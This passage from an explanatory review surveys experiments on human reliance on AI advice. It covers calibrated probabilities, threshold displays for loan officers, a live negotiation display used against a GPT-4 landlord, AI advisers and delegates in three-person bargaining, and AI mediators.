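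Collins expects that such comparisons would more often find people too far from the AI's answer than too close to it. As an example, he reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which participants could use and alter a statistical model's forecasts. Participants who could shift each forecast by a limited amount did about as well as the unaltered model, while those who could change ten forecasts as they liked increased its errors.

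### When people follow the AI too little

Most of these measurements come from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026). Its 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had calibrated, and could look things up online. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy and did not mislead participants about the AI.

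People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but their strengths differed. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI.

So people gave the AI too little influence, and the researchers wanted to know whether participants distrusted it or overrated themselves. They compared judgments made with and without the AI's number and fitted an equation much like the one above. The exponent was 0.8 for the AI's evidence and 1.6 for people's own, so participants treated the AI's number nearly correctly but greatly overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true.

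Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives 80%, and a person's independent research alone supports 30%. The correct combined probability is 63%. With an exponent of 0.8 on the AI's odds and 1.6 on their own, the person arrives at 44% and calls the statement false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own research would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and that correcting their slight neglect of the AI would add only 0.1.

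An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and other colleagues found exponents of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists' own evidence. In the same example, a radiologist would arrive at 41%, which is also too low, but because they distrust the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. If so, a record of the AI's successes might help the radiologist trust it more, while the amateur would need a record of their own mistakes.

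People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. This is partly sensible, since a confident and calibrated AI leaves less to find out. The researchers estimate that the reduced effort made people's own evidence only slightly worse.

### Automating the confident cases

From these results, Agarwal and colleagues derive a policy for deciding which cases people should see. Let V(x) be the probability that a person judges a statement correctly when the display shows a probability x that it is true. Software that decides alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". The software should therefore decide whenever

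max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and it should otherwise pass the case to a person. In the experiment, this meant automating below 33% and above 69%.

For the remaining cases, the software could show people the exact probability or a vaguer one. Let V(p) be people's average accuracy when they are shown probability p, and suppose half the cases have a probability of 40% and half have 60%. Showing the exact numbers gives an average accuracy of [V(0.4) + V(0.6)]/2, while showing "50%" for all of them gives V(0.5). If the graph of V curves upwards, the first value is at least as high as the second, so vaguer numbers cannot improve accuracy. The estimated curve had roughly this shape, so the best policy was to show the exact number.

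The researchers tested the policy against four others on a new group of about 2,000 people.

| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Software decides confident cases; people see the exact number for the rest | 74.9% |
| Software decides confident cases; people see no individual numbers for the rest | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
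| People decide everything and see the exact number | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see no individual numbers | 68.9% |

The exact number raised accuracy by about 3.5 points when people had to decide every case, and it helped most on the cases where the software was confident and people were least needed. When the software decided those cases itself, showing people the number added 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

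As AI improves, people add even less to its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and web access, the best policy would still send 14% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the AI's own 86.4%. If people made every decision themselves while seeing the AI's exact number, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

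Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar advantage for automation on visual puzzles. Twenty people who saw an AI's answer and its probability for every option got 60.5% right. When the researchers recalculated the results as if the AI had decided whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, accuracy rose to 69.5%. This recalculation reused the same people's answers, so it is weaker evidence than the separate test by Agarwal and colleagues.

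### Calibrated coarsening

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes a method for the many settings where a person has to make the final decision for legal or practical reasons. It replaces the AI's exact score with a message that the score is above or below a threshold. The threshold is the score at which a rational person who had only the AI's score would change their decision. This removes information, so it could not help a perfectly rational user, but it can help someone who weighs the score badly.

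Suppose a lender wants to approve every loan that is more likely than not to be repaid. A loan officer gives too much weight to private doubts that add no information beyond the AI's score, and so approves only applicants who score at least 65%. Of 100 applicants who score above 50%, 30 score below 65% and average 58%, and the other 70 average 82%.

An officer who sees the exact scores rejects the 30 and approves the 70. Those decisions are right for about 13 of the 30 and 57 of the 70, or 70 in all. Now suppose the officer sees only "above 50%" for all 100. On average, 75% of such applicants repay, which is enough to overcome the officer's doubts, so the officer approves everyone and is right 75 times.

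The threshold has to be in the right place. If it were 70%, an applicant with a score of 60% would get the same "below" message as one with a score of 10%, and the officer would probably reject both. If it were 30%, applicants with scores of 30% to 50%, whom the officer ought to reject, would get the "above" message.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged ten real applications with each of five displays, in random order.

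| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Exact probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

Specialists were right four percentage points more often with the 50% threshold than with the exact probability, or about three points more often after the researchers adjusted for which applications each person saw. They also spent about three seconds less on each application. But they would have been right 82% of the time if they had always followed the AI, and the threshold closed only about a third of the gap between that figure and their accuracy with the exact probability.

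### Exact numbers or a threshold?

These results seem to conflict with those of Agarwal and colleagues, who found no real difference between showing the exact number and showing a three-level signal. The most likely explanation is that the fact-checkers had information the AI lacked, but the loan specialists did not. The loan specialists' own impressions did not help predict repayment once the AI's score was known, so any weight they gave those impressions was a mistake, and the threshold message reduced that weight. The fact-checkers could search the web, while GPT-4o could not, and their judgments correlated only weakly with the AI's, so they had something of their own to combine with its number.

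Showing only whether the probability is above or below a threshold makes that combination harder. The sales representative with a 75% threshold has separate evidence that doubles the odds, which turns a readout of 70% into 82%. If the display shows only "below 75%", and buyers accept on 40% of the calls with that message, doubling those odds gives 57%. The representative then holds back and misses an offer worth making.

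A company should therefore show the exact number to negotiators who have good evidence the software doesn't have, and consider a threshold for those who don't. Dreyfuss and Hoong could use a fixed threshold of 50% because both kinds of mistake were always equally bad for their participants. In a negotiation, the threshold would have to change whenever the stakes did, for instance if the buyer increased the order.

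### Own judgment first, or the number first?

Another way to limit the AI's influence is to ask people for their own judgment before they see its number. This protects their independent knowledge, but it can also make them cling to their first answer. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw the answers of an AI they knew to be about 76% accurate and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 37% to only 50%, a third of the way to the AI's. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to it.

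*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the order directly, though with text instead of numbers. Its 278 participants saw real product descriptions, AI summaries of customer reviews, and the reviews themselves. The AI summaries influenced people more when they came before the reviews, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position. An AI's summary seems to sway people less once they have looked at the underlying evidence.

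Dreyfuss and Hoong found no effect of order among their loan specialists, but they showed the AI's signal first in only about 10% of cases, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

The order may matter more when people are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people play doctors who used logical rules to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Some people saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation immediately, some saw them only after giving their own answer, some got a mixture of the two, and some had no AI. On-screen timers created the time pressure.

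In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a timer. People changed how they worked when the timer first appeared but largely kept their new habits after it was removed. The researchers therefore gave each of 316 new participants either a timer throughout or none. With a timer, people who saw the recommendation first were faster to answer and followed wrong advice more often than those in the other conditions. This difference did not appear without a timer.

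Following wrong advice more often did not necessarily make people less accurate overall. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, reports that Swaroop and colleagues found faster answers at a similar level of accuracy. When there is little time, the time saved by trusting a good AI can be worth some extra mistakes. Participants who often followed wrong advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Only the more sceptical participants did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone.

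A pathology experiment with 28 participants, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), had a similar result. The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The increase was statistically significant but small, and it could be an improvement if participants had been giving the AI too little weight.

Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people saw the AI's advice after making their own decision. Time pressure sometimes raised their reliance on the advice and sometimes lowered it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

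### What a live contest leaves time for

People tend to slow down when more is at stake, if they can. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer over AI-assisted diagnoses when the researchers made the stakes higher. A representative on the phone with a buyer often can't slow down, and some military decisions allow only seconds. The student experiments added 15 seconds of thought for each uncertain reading, which is too long for most conversations.

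Before the call, the representative can write down a first estimate, list any evidence the software lacks, and work out how likely acceptance must be to justify a final offer. The estimate will go out of date as the buyer talks, so the software could hide its number until the representative enters a new estimate during a natural pause, which takes a few seconds. None of these experiments tested that in a conversation, and the results of Cohen and colleagues suggest that the representative might then move too little toward that number.

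A threshold message takes almost no time to read, but it can exaggerate small changes. For the representative, a final offer is worth −4 at 74% and +4 at 76%, a small difference, yet the message changes from "below" to "above". A buyer who knew the threshold could trigger the offer by pushing the estimate up only two points. A middle level for readings near the threshold would make such changes less misleading, and Agarwal and colleagues found that a three-level signal did not reduce their participants' accuracy.

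People usually have time to read written explanations only during a break. Cohen and colleagues found that people answered 72.5% of questions from a law school entrance test correctly when they saw an AI's reasoning with its prediction, compared with 48.5% when they saw the prediction alone. The same kind of explanation gave no significant advantage on visual puzzles. Reasoning about a contract clause may be worth reading if the representative can ask for ten minutes, but not while the buyer is waiting for a reply.

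Automating the cases where the software is confident takes no time, but it is risky against an opponent, who, unlike a statement from Wikipedia, can change in response to the software. If the software automatically made the final offer whenever its estimate was high enough, a buyer who discovered this could act eager until the offer arrived, then use it as the starting point for further demands.

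## A rental negotiation with a live display of likely agreements

In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people played tenants and agreed on a lease in a text chat with OpenAI's GPT-4, which played the landlord. Each person negotiated first without the live display and then with it.

Each negotiation covered one, three, five or seven issues, such as rent, deposit and pets, from a set of 16. Every issue had seven options, and each option was worth a fixed number of points to each side. Tenants and landlord saw only their own points. These were the points for rent:

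| Monthly rent | Tenant's points | Landlord's points |
|---|---|---|
| $2,300 | 5 | 110 |
| $2,200 | 20 | 95 |
| $2,100 | 40 | 75 |
| $2,000 | 55 | 55 |
| $1,900 | 70 | 35 |
| $1,800 | 85 | 15 |
| $1,700 | 95 | 5 |

The researchers offered tenants a bonus of up to $30 for good results. They instructed GPT-4 to maximise its own points and to avoid compromises that did not raise its score. Each negotiation could last up to 15 rounds or 15 minutes.

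### What the display showed

The zone of possible agreement is the range of terms both sides would accept rather than walk away. If a landlord will take $1,900 or more and a tenant will pay up to $2,100, the zone runs from $1,900 to $2,100. The software did not have the landlord's limit, so it estimated the zone from the landlord's offers. For each issue, it took the range between the lowest and highest options the landlord had proposed and removed any options worth too little to the tenant.

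This estimate can miss much of the real zone. A landlord who has proposed $2,300, $2,200 and $2,100 may be willing to accept $1,900, but the software's range stops at $2,100. Negotiators often start with the terms they want most and concede slowly, so the range will tend to leave out the terms that are best for the tenant.

The first of the display's two widgets, the Negotiation Horizon Grid, had a row for each issue and a column for each of the seven options. Dark green marked options inside the estimated zone, and lighter green marked less promising ones. The tool did not recommend an offer, so tenants could still pass over good options.

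The second widget, the Global Convergence Panel, was a single bar for the whole lease. Its coloured part narrowed as the range of likely terms shrank. Its position and colour, from red to green, showed the tenant's average points for those terms as a share of the tenant's maximum. For example, if rent is the only issue and the zone contains $2,000 and $2,100, the tenant's average is 47.5 points out of 95, which puts the bar at 50%.

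After each exchange, a second copy of GPT-4 extracted the offers from the chat, and the software updated both widgets in about 1.4 seconds. The software calculated probabilities to produce the display, but tenants saw colours rather than percentages, so the display was closer to a score than to a probability readout.

### One update, step by step

The software starts by giving all seven options on an issue the same probability, 1/7. When the landlord proposes an option, the software multiplies that option's probability by 0.8 times a consistency score, the probability of each neighbouring option by 0.4, and the rest by 0.1. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

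new probability = (old probability × weight) / (sum of old probability × weight over all seven options)

Suppose the landlord offers a rent of $2,000, the fourth option, and the consistency score is 1. The seven weights add up to 2, so $2,000 gets 0.8/2, or 40%. If the landlord repeats the offer, $2,000 gets 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 out of a total of 0.50, or 64%.

| Rent | Weight | Start | After one offer of $2,000 | After two |
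|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.8 | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| $1,900 and $2,100 (each) | 0.4 | 14% | 20% | 16% |
| The other four (each) | 0.1 | 14% | 5% | 1% |

The full rule has two more factors. One reduces the probability of options outside the range of the landlord's offers, and reduces it more when those offers are close together. In the researchers' example, the landlord switches between two neighbouring options for five rounds. The software multiplies the probability of every option outside that range by 0.08, and the two options end up with 52% and 45%. If the landlord makes the same offer every time, the published formula multiplies the probability of every other option by zero. Those options would then stay at 0% even if the landlord later proposed one of them, unless the software sets a minimum.

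The other factor is the same for all seven options, so the rescaling cancels it out, although the researchers describe it as a "trust meter" that reduces the influence of an erratic landlord. The landlord's inconsistency can still affect the probabilities through the consistency score in the first weight. Oddly, if that score falls below 0.5, the option the landlord has just proposed gets less weight than its neighbours.

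The colours also hide much of the calculation. The researchers capped the darkness of the green to keep the grid readable. With the values in their example, an option inside the zone reaches the darkest shade at a probability of about 17%, so options at 20% and 90% look the same.

### Are these the landlord's chances of accepting?

The software's percentages make sense as a guess about which option the landlord is aiming for. They cannot be the chances that the landlord would accept each option, because they add up to 100%. A landlord who would accept $2,000 would also accept $2,100, $2,200 and $2,300, so the chances of acceptance would rise with the rent and could total several hundred per cent.

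The weights are also guesses, since Parmar and Silpasuwanchai set the constants using a six-person pilot study and design rules of thumb. They do not claim the values are the best ones. They varied two constants in the colour formula, but only to check that the shades were easy to tell apart. They did not report how often the landlord would have accepted the options in dark green, so the display's calibration and discrimination are unknown. They could measure both by having GPT-4 play the landlord in thousands of simulated negotiations and recording which terms it accepts.

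### How a landlord could bluff

The weights of 0.8 and 0.1 imply a likelihood ratio of 8, so the software treats an offer of $2,000 as eight times as likely from a landlord aiming for $2,000 as from one who would settle for $1,800. But the second landlord also has a good reason to offer $2,000, because a deal at that rent gives the landlord 55 points, compared with 15 at $1,800. The tenant gets 55 points instead of 85.

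Two offers of $2,000 move the display to 64% for $2,000 and 1% for $1,800, whether or not the offers are sincere. One offer may be enough to turn $2,000 the darkest green on the screen, because it puts that rent at 40%, well above the level at which the green stops getting darker.

Suppose half of all landlords would refuse anything below $2,000 and the other half would accept $1,800. The firm landlords always offer $2,000, and 60% of the flexible ones copy them. After one such offer, the odds that the landlord is firm are 1 to 0.6, a probability of 62.5%. If the flexible landlords who made that offer always repeat it, a second offer adds no information and the probability stays at 62.5%. The software's figures of 64% and 1% imply odds of 64 to 1 that the landlord is firm, a probability of more than 98%. The software has used too high a likelihood ratio and counted the same evidence twice.

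An offer is good evidence that the landlord would accept those terms, since the tenant might say yes. It is much weaker evidence that the landlord would refuse a lower rent, but the display treats it as both. The consistency checks do not help, because a bluffer who sticks to one figure looks perfectly consistent. (Traders can mislead a price model in a similar way with orders they plan to cancel.)

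The experiment does not show how much a bluffer could gain. GPT-4's instructions did not mention the display, so they gave it no reason to choose offers that would mislead the software. The researchers suggest testing deceptive opponents in future work. Such a test could use the same leases and tell the landlord how the display works.

### Results with and without the display

The researchers measured each tenant's points as a percentage of the maximum for that negotiation. The table shows the change in this payoff, in standard deviations, as the number of issues increased.

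| Change in number of issues | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | +0.67 | +0.19 |
| From 3 to 5 | −1.12 | −0.18 |
| From 5 to 7 | −0.97 | −0.23 |

Tenants scored higher overall with the display, and its advantage depended on the number of issues. Without the display, payoffs rose from one issue to three and then fell sharply. The rise narrowly missed statistical significance, but both falls were clearly significant. With the display, none of the changes was significant.

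The two sides' combined points were also higher with the display. The researchers measured how far each deal was from being Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Deals made with the display were closer by 0.09 points when there was one issue to negotiate, 5.5 when there were three, 8.9 when there were five and 12.4 when there were seven. This suggests that the display helps more in complex negotiations, but its effect on combined points did not vary significantly with the number of issues.

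Parmar and Silpasuwanchai conclude that the display improved deals without moving value from one side to the other. They base this partly on tenants' payoffs staying stable as the number of issues grew, but that does not show whether the landlord gained or lost when tenants had the display. They also report that deals on seven issues became more balanced, which could mean some value moved to the tenant if the landlord had been ahead before.

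Tenants needed fewer turns with the display and started typing their replies sooner. The paper is inconsistent about total chat time, which was substantially shorter with the display according to the results section but longer according to the discussion and conclusion.

Tenants reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration with the display, and gave it a usability score of 81 out of 100. They were also more satisfied with their strategy and more confident that they had achieved the best possible outcome. The size of the effect on confidence is uncertain, because the paper gives the same statistics for confidence as for time pressure, probably through a copying error. The display made no significant difference to tenants' ratings of their own performance. The researchers did not test whether the more confident tenants had made better deals.

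### Practice or the display?

Everyone completed four negotiations without the display before doing four with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The eight negotiations covered 32 issues in total, drawn from a set of only 16, so tenants must have met many issues more than once. A tenant who remembered what the landlord had conceded on pets could do better the second time without help from the software. Practice might also help most when there are many issues to keep track of, which is when the display seemed most useful.

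The researchers varied the order of the one-, three-, five- and seven-issue negotiations and found that the order made no significant difference to payoffs. This result cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of the display, because nobody used the display first.

The researchers defend the fixed order by arguing that people who had already used the display could not return to a true baseline, since they would remember what they had learned from it. They add that people normally learn a basic system before a more advanced one. The first argument is a good reason not to reverse the order for half the participants and average the results, but neither argument rules out practice as an explanation. The researchers could have measured the effect of practice with a control group that did all eight negotiations without the display. They could also have given half the participants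 the display from the start and compared only the first four negotiations.

An earlier experiment did vary the order. Aydoğan and Jonker (2023), in *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes*, tested software that suggests bids and plots offers by their estimated value to each side. They had 24 computer science students negotiate a job contract twice, once with this support and once without. The table shows the average value of the deals to the students.

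| Order | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| Without support first | 0.470 | 0.532 |
| With support first | 0.407 | 0.497 |

Students did better with support whether they used it first or second. When negotiating without it, those who had already used it did no better than those who had not, so there was no sign of the carry-over that Parmar and Silpasuwanchai feared. But with 12 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The advantage of support was much smaller in the first negotiations alone (0.497 against 0.470) than in the overall averages (0.515 against 0.438).

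The results were also less clear in a second group, of 22 industrial engineering students, ten of whom did better with support and eight without it. In both groups, Aydoğan and Jonker gave the students an estimate of the other side's preferences, so their experiment does not test whether software can work out those preferences from offers.

### Which part of the display helped?

Even if the display caused the whole improvement, the probabilities may not have been responsible. With seven issues and seven options for each, there were 823,543 possible leases. The grid kept track of the landlord's offers and hid options that were bad for the tenant, which would be useful even without probabilities. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai accept that simpler methods might provide some of the same benefits. Comparing their display with a plain grid of past offers would show what the probabilities add.

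The benefits may also depend on having issues that allow joint gains. For example, if the landlord adds electricity and cleaning to an offer that already includes all other utilities, the tenant gains 45 points and the landlord loses 30. The tenant can make up for that loss by conceding something else, so both can come out ahead. Rent leaves less room for this, because when it falls from $2,000 to $1,900, the tenant gains 15 points and the landlord loses 20.

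In a negotiation over price alone, a better deal for one side is usually worse for the other. A display that helped the tenant would then cost the landlord money, and a landlord who knew about the display would have a stronger reason to bluff.

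## Three-person bargaining with an AI adviser, coach or delegate

The display in the rental experiment left every decision to the tenant. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three other kinds of AI help: recommending an offer, criticising one and making one on the person's behalf. The 243 participants bargained in groups of three, so each person's result also depended on how the other two used the same AI.

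### The chip game

The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which 216 people played it without AI. Players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private, randomly drawn value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two separately accept or refuse. If both accept, the software picks one at random. The game ends after nine turns, and players receive the value they gained as a cash bonus.

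Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to Ana and $0.90 to Ben, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If Ana trades Ben five blue chips for five green ones, she gains 5 × (0.50 − 0.20) = $1.50 and he gains 5 × (0.90 − 0.50) = $2.00. A trade twice as large would double both gains. But Ana doesn't know how much Ben values blue chips, and an offer earns nothing if nobody accepts it. Players also profit from offers that others make to them, so Ana may benefit from Ben's AI without using it herself.

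The researchers scored each group by its surplus, the players' total gain as a percentage of the largest total possible without anyone losing. Groups without AI averaged 53.7%. In simulations where Zhu and colleagues' AI played all three positions, the average was 59.5%.

### Preferences and results

All three kinds of help used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended an offer or a reply and explained why, and the player could change it before sending it. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate acted on behalf of the player, who could read its reasons but not stop it. Each group played one game with each kind of help, in random order. Players chose on every turn whether to use the AI, and the software hid their choice from the others.

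| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who preferred it for a future game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Share of offers that players made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Group surplus compared with no AI, in points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offers made with the AI | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, manual offers | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

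The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. Many who preferred the adviser said they liked keeping control, but only the delegate came with a sizeable gain. That gain is uncertain, since it was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10).

The groups without AI also came from the earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to have access to AI or not. Zhu and colleagues write that both experiments paid people $10 plus a bonus, whereas Qian and colleagues report a base payment of $4. The comparison between the delegate and the adviser, which differed by about eight points, is fairer because the same people played with both.

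### Accounting for people who did not use the AI

Between 28% and 38% of players, depending on the kind of help, never used the AI to make an offer. Zhu and colleagues therefore estimated two effects. The first is the effect of having access, averaged over everyone, whether or not they used it. With the delegate, an individual player's gain rose by 2.8 points, from 17.9% of the group's maximum. The second is meant to be the effect on people who used it, and the researchers calculated it by dividing the first by the share of players who did:

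2.8 / 0.646 = 4.3 points

This division is valid only if access to the AI doesn't affect people who don't use it. In a bargaining game it can, because non-users receive other players' offers. In the delegate games, players who never used the AI to make an offer averaged 21.8%, which Zhu and colleagues report as a 21.6% improvement on the 17.9% without AI. Players who did use it averaged 20.1%, 2.2 points above the 17.9% baseline. The division nearly doubles that 2.2-point gain because it counts non-users' gains as part of the effect on users. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate mixes the two.

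The 21.6% gain may not be an effect of the AI either. It narrowly missed statistical significance even before correction, and players chose whether to delegate, so the better bargainers may have chosen not to. Zhu and colleagues think this self-selection explains at least part of the gain. They point out that the adviser games had about as many accepted AI offers, of similar quality, yet non-users in those games did slightly worse than people without AI.

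### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the adviser's and coach's poor results to a "human filter", meaning that people kept much of the AI's good advice from reaching the other players. People often didn't ask for advice, and when they did ask the adviser for an offer, they changed 29% of its recommendations, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of those who used the coach changed their offer after its feedback, and people kept 96% of their initial decisions to accept or refuse. Offers made by hand involved about 10 chips on average, compared with 12 or 13 for offers made with the AI, and in the adviser games, accepted handmade offers created $0.52 less for the two traders.

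Like the fact-checkers who overrated their own research, the players relied too little on the AI, but they had better reasons. The instructions did not tell them that the AI outperformed people. They had 60 seconds per turn and spent more than ten of them waiting for the AI, which left less time to consider its advice. The delegate's moves needed no review. The AI had also shown its advantage only in all-AI groups. Qian and colleagues found that language models usually accept one another's offers, while people refuse more often, so advice that works in an all-AI group may be less useful among people.

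The dollar figures also combine both traders' gains. A player who reduced a recommended trade, for example by asking for a better price, may have lowered the joint gain without personally losing money.

The filter doesn't fully explain why the delegate did better than the adviser. People bypassed the delegate slightly more often, and the accepted AI offers were worth nearly the same in both games. Most of the difference in value per trade came from offers people made themselves, which were worth $3.11 in the delegate games and $2.68 in the adviser games. The delegate games also had about 9% more accepted trades. Players may have learned from the delegate's offers, but they could have learned just as much from the adviser's. They may instead have delegated the difficult turns and kept the easy ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest an experiment in which some players must delegate, which could separate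 these explanations.

The delegate groups, in which people still made half the offers, reached about 62% of the maximum, no worse than the 59.5% in simulations with three AI players. This suggests that human involvement was not the main problem.

The game also leaves out reasons for caution that matter elsewhere. Players were strangers with names such as Bear and Bird, who exchanged offers for about an hour. An even swap that costs a player money in this game may be worthwhile with a supplier the player will meet again next year. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, has registered a field experiment on AI bargaining help for real buyers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

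### From recommendations to probabilities

The AI in this experiment gave recommendations, not probabilities, so the results cannot show whether players would anchor on a number or benefit from better calibration. A probability readout supplies only an estimate of how others will respond, while a recommendation also includes a judgment about what is worth trying.

Qian and colleagues also tested a statistical player that took both steps. For each possible offer, it multiplied its own gain by the probability that someone would accept, then chose the offer with the highest result. Suppose Ana does this on the first turn, knowing only that the other two players' values for blue chips are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0.10 and $1.00. If she asks for five green chips in exchange for five blue ones, anyone who values blue above $0.50 gains by accepting. If she asks for seven, they must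 value blue above $0.70 to gain.

| Ana's offer | Chance that at least one player accepts | Ana's gain if accepted | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blue for 5 green | 80% | $1.50 | $1.20 |
| 5 blue for 7 green | 56% | $2.50 | $1.39 |

The offer that is less likely to be accepted is better for Ana. If the display showed only the chance of acceptance, she might be tempted to give too much away, so it should also show her gain.

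These percentages assume that players accept any trade that profits them. People sometimes refuse profitable trades that seem unfair, so 56% is probably too high for a human group. An opponent could also exploit the assumption. If Ben refuses five for five, the statistical player permanently rules out that he values blue chips at more than $0.50, although their true value to him is $0.90. Ben loses a profit on that turn but can expect better offers later. The statistical players reached 74% to 80% of the maximum surplus, the best result in the study, but they played only against copies of themselves, which never bluffed.

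A readout is closer to the adviser than to the delegate because it leaves the decision to a person, and access to the adviser barely raised the surplus. Even an accurate readout may help just as little if people don't look at it or don't have time to use it.

### Coaching during a two-person negotiation

The Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit*, a set of abstracts from a March 2025 meeting, describes a preregistered experiment that Harang Ju of MIT designed to test live AI coaching in ordinary negotiations. Ju randomly assigned pairs to negotiate without AI or with suggested chat messages. Some suggestions aimed only at fluent writing, and others also aimed at warmth or dominance. Ju expected the suggestions to improve both the deals and people's feelings about them, especially when the style suited the person. The results do not appear to be public. MIT Executive Education lists among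 its lessons from AI negotiation research that real-time feedback can improve performance "if applied thoughtfully", but gives no figures.

A test of live coaching also needs a group that gets general advice beforehand, since that might work just as well. *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (2019) included such a group in its study of bargaining between a buyer and a seller. It compared 100 conversations without coaching, 100 in which the seller read fixed tips first, and 100 in which the tips changed with the conversation.

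*ACE* (2024) tested AI coaching between negotiations. After their first negotiation, 46 buyers received feedback from an AI and 50 did not. In the second, the coached buyers paid $12,485 on average and the others paid $13,091. The coached group had already paid $233 less in the first negotiation, before any feedback, so about $370 of the $606 difference arose after the coaching. Such feedback avoids the time pressure of a live call, but it can't help with the deal just made.

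### An AI that hears both sides

An intermediary that serves both sides can ask each what it wants, whereas an adviser to one side has to guess what the other wants, and the other side has reasons to mislead it. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested such an intermediary in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, with pairs who negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, once a pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

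People have a reason to be open after they reach a deal. A buyer with an upcoming product launch will hide the deadline while the price is undecided, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. After the deal, the buyer can reveal the deadline at little risk, since the original price stands if either side refuses to change it.

Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 pairs, and the AI mostly added terms on matters such as payment dates and the transfer of the domain. Satisfaction averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 among pairs who kept their first agreement. This is good evidence that people liked the revised deals but weaker evidence that the deals were worth more, because Yang and Nyarko did not score the agreements. The comparison group also had no interview, so some of the satisfaction may have come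 from the extra attention.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested an intermediary that worked during the negotiation. In their experiment, 164 people played online sellers in a dispute over a refund and bad reviews, with an AI playing the angry buyer. Some had an AI mediator, some an untrained human mediator and some none. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

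The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, and the human mediators did so at 7% of theirs. When the two sides' priorities differed most, so that trade-offs could help both, pairs with the AI mediator seemed to gain more in total, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.056). Disputes ended without agreement 47% of the time with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

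Whom an AI works for also determines what it can show. Suppose a landlord is asking for $2,100 in rent but would accept $1,900. The tenant's AI adviser can estimate and display the chance that the landlord would accept $1,900. If the landlord has told an AI intermediary the limit in confidence, the intermediary knows the answer, but showing the tenant "100%" would betray the landlord. It can instead propose complete terms and let each side answer privately, so it has less use for a live probability readout.

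By that standard, the delegate in the chip game was an odd representative, because it worked for one player, yet players who never used it to make an offer earned more than those who did. Zhu and colleagues regard this as reassuring evidence that the AI did not exploit people, but a company paying for its own negotiator might be disappointed by the same result.

### The cost of being seen as AI

Zhu and colleagues hid the use of AI from the other players and warn that its benefits might disappear if people knew about it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured how people respond to opponents merely labelled as AI. Their 2,234 participants played in groups of three, and in each round at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made all the decisions.

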